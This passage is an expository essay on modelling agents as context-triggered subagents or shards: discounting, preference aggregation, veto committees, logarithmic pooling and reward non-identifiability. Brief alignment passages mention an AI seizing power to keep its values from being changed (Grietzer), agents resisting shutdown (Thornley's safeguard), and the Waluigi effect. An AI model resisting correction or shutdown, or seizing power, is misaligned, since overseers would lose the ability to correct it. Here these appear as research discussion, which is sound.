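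A detour can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a longer route avoids the shop and leads to a salad worth 2, but the extra walking subtracts 0.5, so the detour is worth 1.5 by the weights the walker has at home. If the walker expects to keep those weights, the short route looks better because it appears to lead to the same salad without the extra walking. If the walker foresees the change in weights, the detour looks better because the short route leads to a doughnut worth only 1 by the weights at home. Someone who simply enjoys doughnuts more at the window has no reason to take the detour.

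*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models almost the same walk. It calls a planner "naive" if it expects its future choices to follow its present values and "sophisticated" if it predicts those choices correctly. The naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop, while the sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The cause in the model is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome's value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Such an agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

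Hyperbolic discounting and context-triggered weights can thus produce the same routes. A researcher could tell them apart by covering the shop window. The doughnut would be just as close, so an agent that discounts by delay should still give in, but an agent whose doughnut unit responds to the sight of doughnuts should be more likely to walk on.

Evans and colleagues also built a program that infers preferences from routes while allowing for these biases. In one set of three walks, the agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, yet the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version that assumed consistent planning inferred a preference for doughnuts. The context-weighted model does not identify an overall preference. In that model, the walker prefers salad at home and doughnuts at the window, and calling either one the real preference requires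 a further argument, such as an appeal to what the walker endorses.

*Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) shows that choices alone can refute the naive model, even though researchers observe routes rather than plans. Suppose East Street leads to a café and a noodle bar, and West Street only to the doughnut shop. A naive agent that takes East Street must prefer something there to a doughnut, whatever it was planning to eat. If it takes West Street on another day, with the same options and the same starting preferences, no naive plan explains both choices. An agent that chooses by softmax will sometimes take the worse street, so a researcher would need to observe many walks instead of two. Data from a maze-solving network bear on whether trained agents have such reversals at all.

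### What consistency requires

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi applies when the preferences of every unit and of the whole agent satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all its units are. The agent's value for any option must then be a weighted sum of the units' values, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. An agent whose weights depend on context must therefore violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

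Building on this theorem, Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, showed that even constant weights are not enough if the units discount the future differently. His example is an agent that each day either plays or works. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two units' values gives these totals:

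| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and puts work off again. It therefore plays every day, which is the worst plan of the four. Pitis proved that if the agent's preferences depend only on its current state, no aggregation rule can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and also be dynamically consistent for every combination of discounts.

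His remedy is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each unit's weight by that unit's discount. After one day of play, the play unit has a weight of 0.5 and the work unit 0.9. Working from then on scores 2.70, more than the 2.68 for another day of play, so the agent keeps to its plan. Consistency therefore permits weights to change, but only in this way, so an agent whose weights jump at the sight of a doughnut is not consistent.

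A fully consistent agent must always follow the preferences it had at the first step, so Pitis did not conclude that agents should always be consistent. He also extended the result to softmax policies like the one in the context-weighted model, but he justified this on practical grounds, not as a requirement of rationality.

### Baker's bidding table

The examples so far contain one trigger at a time, but real situations contain several. Garrett Baker took up this problem in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, after complaining that shard theory had no way of attaching numbers to its concepts. He imagined an agent with a shard that likes doughnuts and a shard that likes being thin, and gave each a number of bids for each context:

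| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

Baker left open whether an agent in several contexts at once should add its bids or multiply them. Suppose a room contains a doughnut and a mirror, and another doughnut is next door. Adding gives the doughnut shard 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 bids and the thinness shard 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. Multiplying gives them 50 and 10. If the chance of following a shard is proportional to its bids, the agent follows the doughnut shard 57% of the time under addition and 83% under multiplication. Over 50 visits to such a room, it would get about 29 doughnuts under addition and 42 under multiplication, a large enough difference to detect.

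The two rules also give different results for irrelevant features. Suppose a pot plant contributes 1 bid to each shard. In a room with only the plant and a doughnut, multiplication leaves the odds at 10 to 1. Addition changes them to 11 to 2, so the doughnut shard's share falls from 91% to 85%. Under the additive rule, neutral features should probably contribute 0 bids.

These percentages assume proportional choice, which Baker did not specify. If the bids are instead weights in the softmax formula, and each shard scores its preferred action 1 and the alternative 0, the probability of eating the doughnut is 98% under addition and nearly 100% under multiplication, so the rules would be hard to tell apart in that room. A fair test has to fix the choice rule and estimate the table from rooms with one feature each before anyone looks at the rooms that combine features.

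Baker thought experiments could also show how the effect of doughnuts depends on their number and location. A second doughnut probably adds less than the first, and a doughnut next door may add little when there is already one in the room. He proposed training an agent in a grid of rooms with randomly placed doughnuts and mirrors. The agent would earn 1 for eating a doughnut, lose 10 several steps later, and perhaps earn 0.5 for avoiding a room with a doughnut in it. Ideally, these rewards would reliably produce a chosen set of shards, so that researchers could observe how the shards' bids combine.

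### Fitting the model to behaviour

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) have already run a test of this kind on people. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* analyses the movements of 25 students who walked through a virtual room containing a path, targets to collect and obstacles to avoid. In each trial, the students were told to follow the path only, follow it and avoid obstacles, follow it and collect targets, or do all three. The model had one unit for each subtask, each with a reward r and a discount γ. A unit scored a step by r·γᵈ, where d is the remaining distance to the object. The model added up the scores and used softmax to predict the direction of the next step.

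The researchers then compared the units' values from the two-part tasks to those they estimated from the task with all three parts.

| Unit | Reward from the two-part tasks | Reward from the three-part task | Discount from the three-part task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0.177 | 0.180 | 0.768 |
| Obstacles | 0.415 | 0.422 | 0.679 |
| Path | 0.408 | 0.398 | 0.936 |

The rewards barely changed, as expected if the units were separate and combined by addition. The values for objects that people were told to ignore were less stable. On the three-part task, the model's predicted direction was off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a model without separate units. Part of that gap may be because the second model performs poorly with little data, and Zhang and colleagues had only about 100 steps per trial.

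The units in the fitted model can't be combined into one utility function the way Sarsa units can, because they have different discounts and because each unit's score assumes that the walker will go straight to that unit's object. Different discounts are the condition behind Pitis's procrastinator. The researchers chose the three units in advance and built them into the instructions, so the fit supports the claim that people's steps can be predicted this way, but is much weaker evidence that their brains contain three subagents.

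*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) takes a more flexible approach. It describes an animal's reward as a set of features whose weights vary over time, and estimates those weights from the animal's movements. It tests this method first on simulated tasks where the true rewards are available for comparison, then on mice in a maze. Weights that vary over time need not depend on context, so to support the context-weighted model, a researcher would have to show that the same weights return whenever the same context does.

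### When to reject the model

A reader asked Baker how anyone could test shard theory in reality. He answered with the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. A researcher might propose one shard for going towards the cheese and another for going to the upper right corner, with bids that depend on the distance to the cheese or the time since the start. Baker gave two results that would refute this proposal:

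- No consistent function from contexts to bids accurately predicts what the agent does.
- The functions that do predict it fail to compress the observations. An extreme case is a list of every situation the agent could be in, with its move written next to each.

The compression condition rules out the most obvious way to rescue a failed model, adding a context for every surprise. Counting bits makes the condition exact. In a maze with 1,000 situations and four possible moves in each, a plain list of moves takes 2,000 bits. If a description of the two shards, their bids and the model's remaining errors takes 300 bits, the shards have captured a real regularity, but not if it takes 2,100. Baker set no threshold for accuracy or compression, and the choice matters given mathematical results on how much such models can fit.

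Someone in the same discussion also asked what would stop a theorist from explaining any behaviour by saying that a shard had bid for it. The questioner suggested that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted maximisers of expected utility, and Baker basically agreed. That answer makes his model testable by narrowing shard theory to exclude reflexes. A failed test would count against the particular shards the researcher proposed, and a shard theorist could then propose different ones.

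### Grietzer's two-part utility function

So far each unit has valued some result, such as juice, doughnuts or fruit. People also value ways of acting. Peli Grietzer's *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* defines a shard for such values, which he sums up as "promote x x-ingly". An honest person, for example, promotes honesty by honest means. Every action gets a rating for its x-ness, and the shard's expected utility for an action a is the sum of two parts:

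V(a) = f(x-ness of a) + h(expected total x-ness of the agent's future actions, given a)

Both f and h are bounded, and h has the tighter limits. The definition gives no numbers, but suppose f runs from 0 for a flat lie to 10 for complete candour, and h runs from 0 to 3. If complete candour now leads to a future worth 0.5, it totals 10.5. A slightly evasive answer that scores 8 now and leads to a future worth 3 totals 11, so the shard prefers it. A flat lie that leads to the same future totals only 3, the most any flat lie can score, so the shard accepts small lapses for the sake of later honesty but refuses large ones.

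Grietzer wanted to describe how an AI might value traits like transparency, niceness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He argued that an AI that maximised its own lifetime corrigibility might seize power to prevent humans from ever changing that value, but he also expected a capable agent to find a way around a bare prohibition. He offered the formula as a description of the shard's behaviour and did not assume that the agent represents x-ness or the two functions anywhere, a position close to that of the formalists about utility.

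The formula doesn't fit neatly into the context-weighted model. A score Qᵢ is a plain sum of expected utilities over time, whereas h flattens out as future x-ness accumulates, so the proof that units add up to one utility function no longer applies. The shard can also be dynamically inconsistent without any change of context. When it rates plans today, a lie told tomorrow counts only through h, so the shard may favour a plan in which the agent lies tomorrow and is honest for years afterwards. Tomorrow the lie counts through f, and the shard rejects the plan. Grietzer could reply that making such a plan is already dishonest and should get a low rating today. That depends on how one rates plans for x-ness, which the definition leaves open.

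He expects a shard of this form to become powerful only if x is self-promoting, meaning that acting with more x-ness typically leads to more x-ness later. This has to happen in three ways.

1. Reinforcing some actions with high x-ness must make other such actions more likely, including kinds the agent has never tried. An arbitrary property, such as acting on even-numbered seconds, would probably fail.
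2. The actions must create opportunities for more of the same, even if the agent's policy stays fixed. Grietzer's example is acting. One could become president of the United States and then use the fame to work with great directors. But a young actor who performs well in a regional theatre also gains skills, a reputation and better directors, so good acting pays for itself. Giving away one's savings is generous but leaves less to give.
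3. The shard must keep developing and extending its influence, or other shards will crowd it out. Grietzer believes that this follows from the other two.

Researchers could test the effects of learning and opportunity separately, at least for an x they can rate. They could prompt an agent to take actions with high x-ness and measure its later x-ness, once with its weights frozen and once with training on. An increase with frozen weights would reflect better opportunities, and any further increase with training would reflect what the agent had learned.

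Grietzer's later essay in The Gradient, *After Orthogonality*, goes further and argues that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, rather than having goals. In a practice, actions that score well by the practice's own standards reliably, though not always, lead to more such actions. In the earlier post, he was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement of actions with high x-ness would produce a shard with this two-part form, even for an x that meets all three conditions.

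## How several subagents make one agent

The context-weighted model adds up its units' scores, so a strong preference in one unit can outweigh a weaker one in another. Subagents could also combine under a rule that prevents this trade-off, such as one that gives each subagent a veto over any change. The rule determines whether the whole agent has a utility function, and whether the subagents would gain by merging into a single agent that has one.

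### A committee in which every member has a veto

Suppose an agent holds some cartons of juice and some toys, written as a pair (juice, toys). One of its two subagents wants only more juice, and the other wants only more toys. Whenever someone offers to swap everything the agent holds for a different bundle, the agent accepts if at least one subagent gains and neither loses.

An agent holding (2, 0) refuses to swap it for (0, 2), because the juice member would lose two cartons. An agent holding (0, 2) refuses the opposite swap, because the toy member would lose two toys. If the agent starts with nothing, it takes whichever bundle it is offered first and then refuses the other. Its final bundle therefore depends on the order of the offers, even though its members and their utility functions never change. Someone who saw only a sequence in which juice was offered first might wrongly conclude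 that the agent prefers juice to toys.

The agent refuses both swaps, but it is not indifferent between (2, 0) and (0, 2). If it were, the two bundles would have the same utility, and (0, 3), which the agent prefers to (0, 2), would have a higher utility than (2, 0). But an agent holding (2, 0) also refuses to swap it for (0, 3), so no utility function over bundles fits these choices. The agent neither prefers one of the original two bundles to the other nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

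In a 2019 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such an agent is not irrational. A veto committee never pays for a series of swaps that leaves it where it started, because each swap it accepts makes at least one member better off and no member worse off. Agents with cyclic preferences will pay for such a series, which is a common argument for utility functions. Wentworth also argued that a veto committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles and the agent keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference. Each member ranks all the options in a way that respects the agent's preferences. If the agent refuses to swap A and B in either direction, one member ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension. It is 1 for an agent with an ordinary ranking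 and 2 for the agent with juice and toys.

Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Every trader can refuse a trade, and what each trader wants depends partly on how rich they are. Two histories can lead to the same prices but leave different traders rich, and the market will then respond differently to the next offer.

The model does not predict what the agent will do if it has nothing and someone offers it a choice between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Wentworth accepted that this depends on internal structure that the preferences don't specify. A reader also objected that people who say a mind contains subagents mean more than that its preferences are incomplete. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is already a serious constraint, and distinguished behaving like a committee from being built as one. He conjectured that evolution would rarely produce the behaviour without the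 architecture, because a small change to a committee usually yields another committee, while a small change to some other design would probably introduce cycles and waste resources.

### Contracts between members

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that the members would gain by signing contracts with each other, and that these contracts would turn the committee into a single utility maximiser. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping.

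| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. If they agree to give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

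This exchange can also leave one of them worse off. If offers of pepperoni are three times as common as offers of anchovy, David's expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. When the two sign, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one in three. They then expect to eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on the remaining quarter of evenings. David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

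The same method works whenever the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. If no three options fit this pattern, the options fall into ranked tiers, and a utility function can describe the agent's choices. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that a committee has a reason to keep signing contracts until it acts as one utility maximiser.

They acknowledged that it is odd for the members to ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts, although a designer or a training process could supply the foresight that the members lack. They also acknowledged that the members must agree on how likely each offer is, and that bargaining can fail. Another commenter pointed out that contracts may take a lot of resources to make, and that even rational traders sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit both, for instance when each hides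 how much they want something.

### Planning without merging

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) had already disputed the general claim behind this argument, that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if the agent would prefer the result of another available strategy. Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim and found that none of them states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, but does not show that an agent with other preferences will lose anything.

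Thornley replied that the loss in the pizza example comes from the veto rule, which is applied to only one swap at a time. An agent that plans ahead can see that accepting anchovy now will let it get pepperoni later. He proposed that the agent should reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one. It should choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Such an agent never keeps mushroom when it knows it could get pepperoni, but it still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy. An agent that cannot foresee the offer of pepperoni will not know it is missing anything, so it has no reason to sign a contract either. Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley answered that it can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery and choose between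 lotteries by the same rule.

Under Thornley's rule, the agent may swap mushroom for anchovy and then keep the anchovy, which leaves John worse off than if he had used his veto. That does not matter if "John" is only part of a description of one agent's preferences, since the agent had no preference between mushroom and anchovy. But if John is a real component that acts to protect his own utility, he has a reason to block the first swap or demand a contract. Whether a committee would merge therefore depends partly on whether its members exist as separate decision-makers inside the agent, which we cannot determine from the agent's preferences.

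Petersen (2023) formalized the planning reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's rule lets an agent choose any plan that is acceptable now, unless at an earlier point it strictly preferred another plan that is also acceptable now. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule can't be forced into a sure loss, and never accepts one or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

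Another worry is that the agent might gradually complete its preferences as it makes choices, which Petersen calls trammelling. In his example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there, but it could equally well have chosen the water. Petersen argued that the mule has not acquired a preference, because both plans were permissible at the start. For agents that encounter choices they had never considered, he proved that completion occurs only if new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options then limits how far it can go.

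In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a commenter replied that the rule merely moves all of the trammelling to the first step, after which the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. The commenter is counting what the agent does after choosing a plan, whereas Petersen counts the plans it could have chosen. Observing the agent over many fresh starts could help show whether its preferences are incomplete. If it sometimes picks (2, 0) and sometimes (0, 2), and still does so after someone adds a toy to the second bundle, it is unlikely to be breaking a tie between two equal utilities.

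The question matters to Thornley because he hopes to train AI agents that have no preference between shutting down early and running for longer, so that they will neither resist shutdown nor seek it. If such agents tended to complete their preferences, this safeguard could disappear.

### Subagents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) defines a subagent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes, without any trades or holdings. The subagent's utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), so an outcome has higher utility when the subagent gives it higher probability. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because the standard training objective for these models rewards a high log-probability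 for the text in the training data.

The whole agent is the weighted *logarithmic pool* of its members:

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights βᵢ add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 as well. Applying softmax to the weighted average of the members' utilities gives the same pooled distribution. The pool therefore has the same form as the context-weighted model, with log Pᵢ as each unit's score and fixed weights. Many networks add up several contributions before a final softmax, and these networks are logarithmic pools in this sense.

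The *linear pool* averages the probabilities directly:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

The linear pool is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide, so it corresponds to switching between units rather than blending them, as the logarithmic pool does. The logarithmic pool also gives each member with a positive weight a kind of veto, because if that member assigns an outcome a probability of zero, the pool does too. The theorems assume that every probability is positive, so no member has a complete veto, but a member can still make an outcome very unlikely.

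To determine whether a member benefits from joining, Lee and colleagues define its *welfare gap*:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The first term is the member's average utility when outcomes follow the pool, and the second is its average utility when they follow its own distribution. If the gap is positive, the member does better in the group than alone. Here are two pairs of members with equal weights, where the three outcomes are juice, toys and company:

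| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Member 2 | 0.9, 0.03, 0.07 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908, 0.046, 0.046 | 0.505, 0.247, 0.247 |
| Welfare gap of each member | +0.006 | −0.017 |

Pooling helps member 1 by making juice, the shared favourite, slightly more likely, but hurts it by moving some probability from toys to company, which it likes less. In the first pair, member 1 gains about 0.019 in average utility from the first effect and loses about 0.014 from the second. In the second pair, it gains about 0.003 and loses about 0.019, because juice is not much better than toys for member 1 and the pool shifts more probability towards company.

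With only two outcomes, two members that differ can never both gain. If member i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap is

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The pool's x always lies between x₁ and x₂. If both members favour the first outcome but one favours it more strongly, pooling helps the weaker supporter and harms the stronger one. If they favour different outcomes, pooling harms both. For example, if the members give the first outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.6, and their gaps are about −0.55 and −0.66.

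Lee and colleagues proved that when there are three or more outcomes, groups of any size exist in which every member gains. This holds for any choice of weights, provided no member has all the weight. They built these groups by giving every member the same strong favourite and a different minor interest. But they proved that for some sets of members, no positive weights let everyone gain.

Linear pooling can never make some members better off without making others worse off, however many outcomes there are. The reason is clearer if the welfare gap is written another way:

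Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. KL measures how far the pool is from the member's distribution and is never negative. A member gains only if the pool is less uncertain than the member by more than that distance. A linear pool averages the members' distributions, and an average of different distributions is always more uncertain than its members are on average, so at least one member must lose. The linear pool of the first pair is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Juice is no more likely than before, and each member loses about 0.017.

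The same formula limits what a welfare gain can mean. A member that gives juice a probability of 0.9 would get its highest average utility if juice were certain, not under its own distribution. When every member of a group gains, the pooled distribution is less uncertain than any member's own. This kind of gain is quite different from John and David's, which came from exchanging concessions.

Lee and colleagues also examined what happens when a subagent is itself made of subagents. That subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a person may benefit from joining a productive team while their desire to sleep is less satisfied. Splitting an agent into near-copies of itself can't make every copy strictly better off.

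The theory has been applied to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. Suppose training increases the weight of a benevolent member, "Luigi", but barely changes the pool as a whole. To cancel out Luigi's extra influence, either another member that leans the same way must lose weight or one that leans the opposite way must gain some. This conclusion depends heavily on overall behaviour staying almost the same, but training that succeeds in making a model noticeably kinder does change its overall behaviour. According to a second theorem, for a given small change to the model, bringing out the opposing member and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

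The theory covers a single time step, so it describes how members jointly choose one token, not how they carry out a plan. It cannot represent the walker who leaves home for a salad and eats a doughnut unless someone adds an account of how the distributions or weights change along the way. It also provides no procedure for finding the subagents of a given network. Lee and colleagues say that the members need not correspond to any circuit or persona that a researcher could identify. They proved that any distribution can be split into any number of different members, so the existence of a split is not evidence about how a network works inside.

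### Whether the units merge

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the paper, has said that shard theory mostly restates the common default view that neural networks are collections of heuristics. He thinks its proponents were so keen to reject the picture of a rational utility maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Ngo would prefer a theory in which simple heuristics combine into subagents, which combine into larger subagents that pursue goals more consistently. For example, a person's ordinary concern for other people's welfare might develop into a utilitarian subagent that applies one principle everywhere.

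Another critic considered shard theory an improvement on earlier models but found a similar gap in it. The theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, but it doesn't explain how the rules become such shards. The same step was already unexplained for whole agents, and shard theory leaves it unexplained for the shards within them.

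Turner denied ignoring the question. He said he had written about it in some detail and had further unpublished ideas, but he agreed that a substantial gap remained. He had stopped partly because he was burned out and felt he was failing to get his intuitions across. He had also come to think that theory mattered less than checking whether real systems develop several situational shards at all, and had turned to experiments.

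Turner is closer to his critics on whether shards eventually merge than Ngo's complaint suggests. He expects a wide range of shard-based minds to end up maximising expected utility. In his example, an agent has one shard that cares about dogs and another that cares about diamonds. If the dog-shard makes the agent daydream about dogs at work, the agent may end up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds. A decision procedure that avoids such interference would then serve both shards better, and the agent would adopt one given enough time and ability to modify itself.

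Turner regards this as a fairly mild claim, because the shards would choose the utility function to serve what they already care about. They would reject a function if they could see that it would lead to a bizarre result, such as a universe filled with tiny objects that only technically count as dogs and diamonds. They would also have little reason to work out what to do in situations they never expect to face.

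Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had pressed Turner on this point, asked why the shards wouldn't merge into an explicit utility function that represents both their values. That seemed to him the best way to guarantee that they never interfere with each other again, though he did not claim to know that it was inevitable. He also doubted that merging would be safe. Shards that are not very intelligent might choose a bad utility function by mistake, or competition might force them to merge before they were ready. A function that suited an AI's shards also might not suit humans.

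In Turner's argument, as in Wentworth and Lorell's, the parts merge because each expects to gain, so the same conditions apply. The dog-shard must foresee what it loses by daydreaming and commit itself to stopping, but Turner has guessed that even advanced shards lack world models of their own. A training process that penalises wasted effort could produce the same result without any negotiation.

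Ngo doubts that merging is the natural end point. He has been developing a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent remains a coalition of subagents. A commenter objected that such a coalition would be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. Ngo replied that this would waste most of what they could gain by compromising. In the example of the baby choosing between juice, toys and a high chair with some of each, a random leader would choose its own favourite, giving each unit an expected score of 1.5, while the high chair gives both 2. Ngo granted that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, as countries do, but argued that dictatorships tend to lose out to countries that avoid this.

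Merging should also be visible in behaviour. An agent that is still a veto committee ends up with juice or toys depending on which offer comes first. Once its members have merged, it should end up with the same bundle in either order, unless it values the two equally. Researchers could make the same offers in both orders at several points during training and see whether the effect of order disappears.

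## Why behaviour alone cannot identify the units

A theorist who can choose an agent's units and contexts after seeing its behaviour can always find a choice that fits. The claim that an agent "can be modelled as context-triggered subagents" therefore rules out almost no behaviour until the theorist restricts the model. The same problem arises, and is easier to see, for an agent with a single utility function.

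### One utility function fits any policy

Suppose a mouse ignores the cheese and walks in circles. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a reward function that pays an agent for doing whatever its policy π prescribes:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

The mouse receives the maximum reward at every step, so walking in circles is optimal. A similar reward function exists for a policy that acts at random. If the reward is log π(a | s) and the agent considers only the next step, applying softmax to the rewards recovers the policy's original probabilities.

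Rohin Shah argued on these grounds that an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense. A reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. In any case, R_π cannot be used to predict behaviour, because the observer has to know the policy before writing the function down and so cannot write it for a square the mouse has never visited.

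A reward of zero everywhere also fits any policy, since every action is then equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a program that infers rewards from behaviour cannot always recognise indifference without misjudging some agents that do have goals. An indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like a cheese-seeker, so a program that recognised its indifference would also label the real cheese-seeker indifferent.

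Excluding these odd functions still leaves many candidates. Suppose two mice live in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with cheese in C and a discount γ of 0.9. One mouse gets 1 for reaching the cheese. The other gets nothing for cheese, but loses 0.09 for stepping left in A, where it bumps into a wall, and 0.19 for stepping left in B. Both do best by going right. If each expects to act optimally from then on, the gap between its scores for right and left is 0.09 in A and 0.19 in B for both mice, so under softmax they also make mistakes equally often.

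The second reward function comes from a general method for changing the first. The method assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which no action can change. In the corridor, Φ is 0.9 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that behaviour in a fixed environment determines a reward function only up to such changes, however much data the observer has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the corresponding ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories.

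Changing the environment can distinguish the two mice. If someone puts glass in front of the cheese, the first mouse no longer has a reason to go right, while the second still avoids going left. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for agents that choose in a softmax-like way, observing behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity. An observer may not need the exact reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new environments if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states. These results assume that the agent has one reward function and plans for it in a known way.

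### Several rankings fit any choices

Now suppose an agent chooses a from the menu {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}. No single ranking explains both choices, because the first requires a to rank above b and the second requires the reverse. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, allow an agent several rankings. Their rule is that on every menu, the chosen option must be the best one available according to at least one ranking. Two rankings are enough here:

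- Ranking 1: a, then c, then b
- Ranking 2: b, then c, then a

Ranking 1 explains the choice of a from the full menu, and ranking 2 explains the choice of b from {a, b}. But if the agent had chosen a from {a, b}, ranking 1 would have explained that. The same goes for {a, c} and {b, c}, because the two rankings order each pair in opposite ways. There are eight possible patterns of choice from the three pairs, and the two rankings together fit all eight. A single ranking with a at the top fits only one pattern, which depends on whether b or c comes second.

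Kalai and colleagues proved that n − 1 rankings can explain any choices from menus of n options. They pick an option, z, that the agent does not choose from the full menu, and for each other option x they construct a ranking with x first and z second. When the agent chooses x, the ranking headed by x explains the choice. When the agent chooses z, the menu must be missing at least one other option x, so z is the best available option in the ranking headed by x. With ten options, nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices from all 1,013 menus of two or more options.

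The result also suggests a test. Kalai and colleagues proved that as the number of options, n, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain falls towards zero. It is therefore unusual for an agent's choices among many options to fit only two or three rankings. Kalai and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs.

The number of rankings is a crude measure, however. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. This is the pattern above, with steak as a, chicken as b and frog's legs as c. Two rankings explain these choices convincingly because a simple rule determines which ranking applies to each menu. The diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, and so trusts the steak whenever they are on the menu. Kalai and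 colleagues acknowledged that this simplicity is part of the appeal and called for research on "structured" explanations, which in the terms used for shards meant asking for a rule about context.

Some simple habits also need many rankings. It takes log₂ n rankings, rounded up, to describe someone who always orders the second-cheapest of n wines, or four for 16 wines. For a voter who always picks the median of n candidates on a left-right scale, it takes nearly n − 1 when n is large. Kalai and colleagues thought such a voter might be better described as balancing two opposed rankings in every choice. Their method switches from one ranking to another instead of blending them, so the failure of a switching model does not refute a blended one.

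### How many selves, and in which contexts

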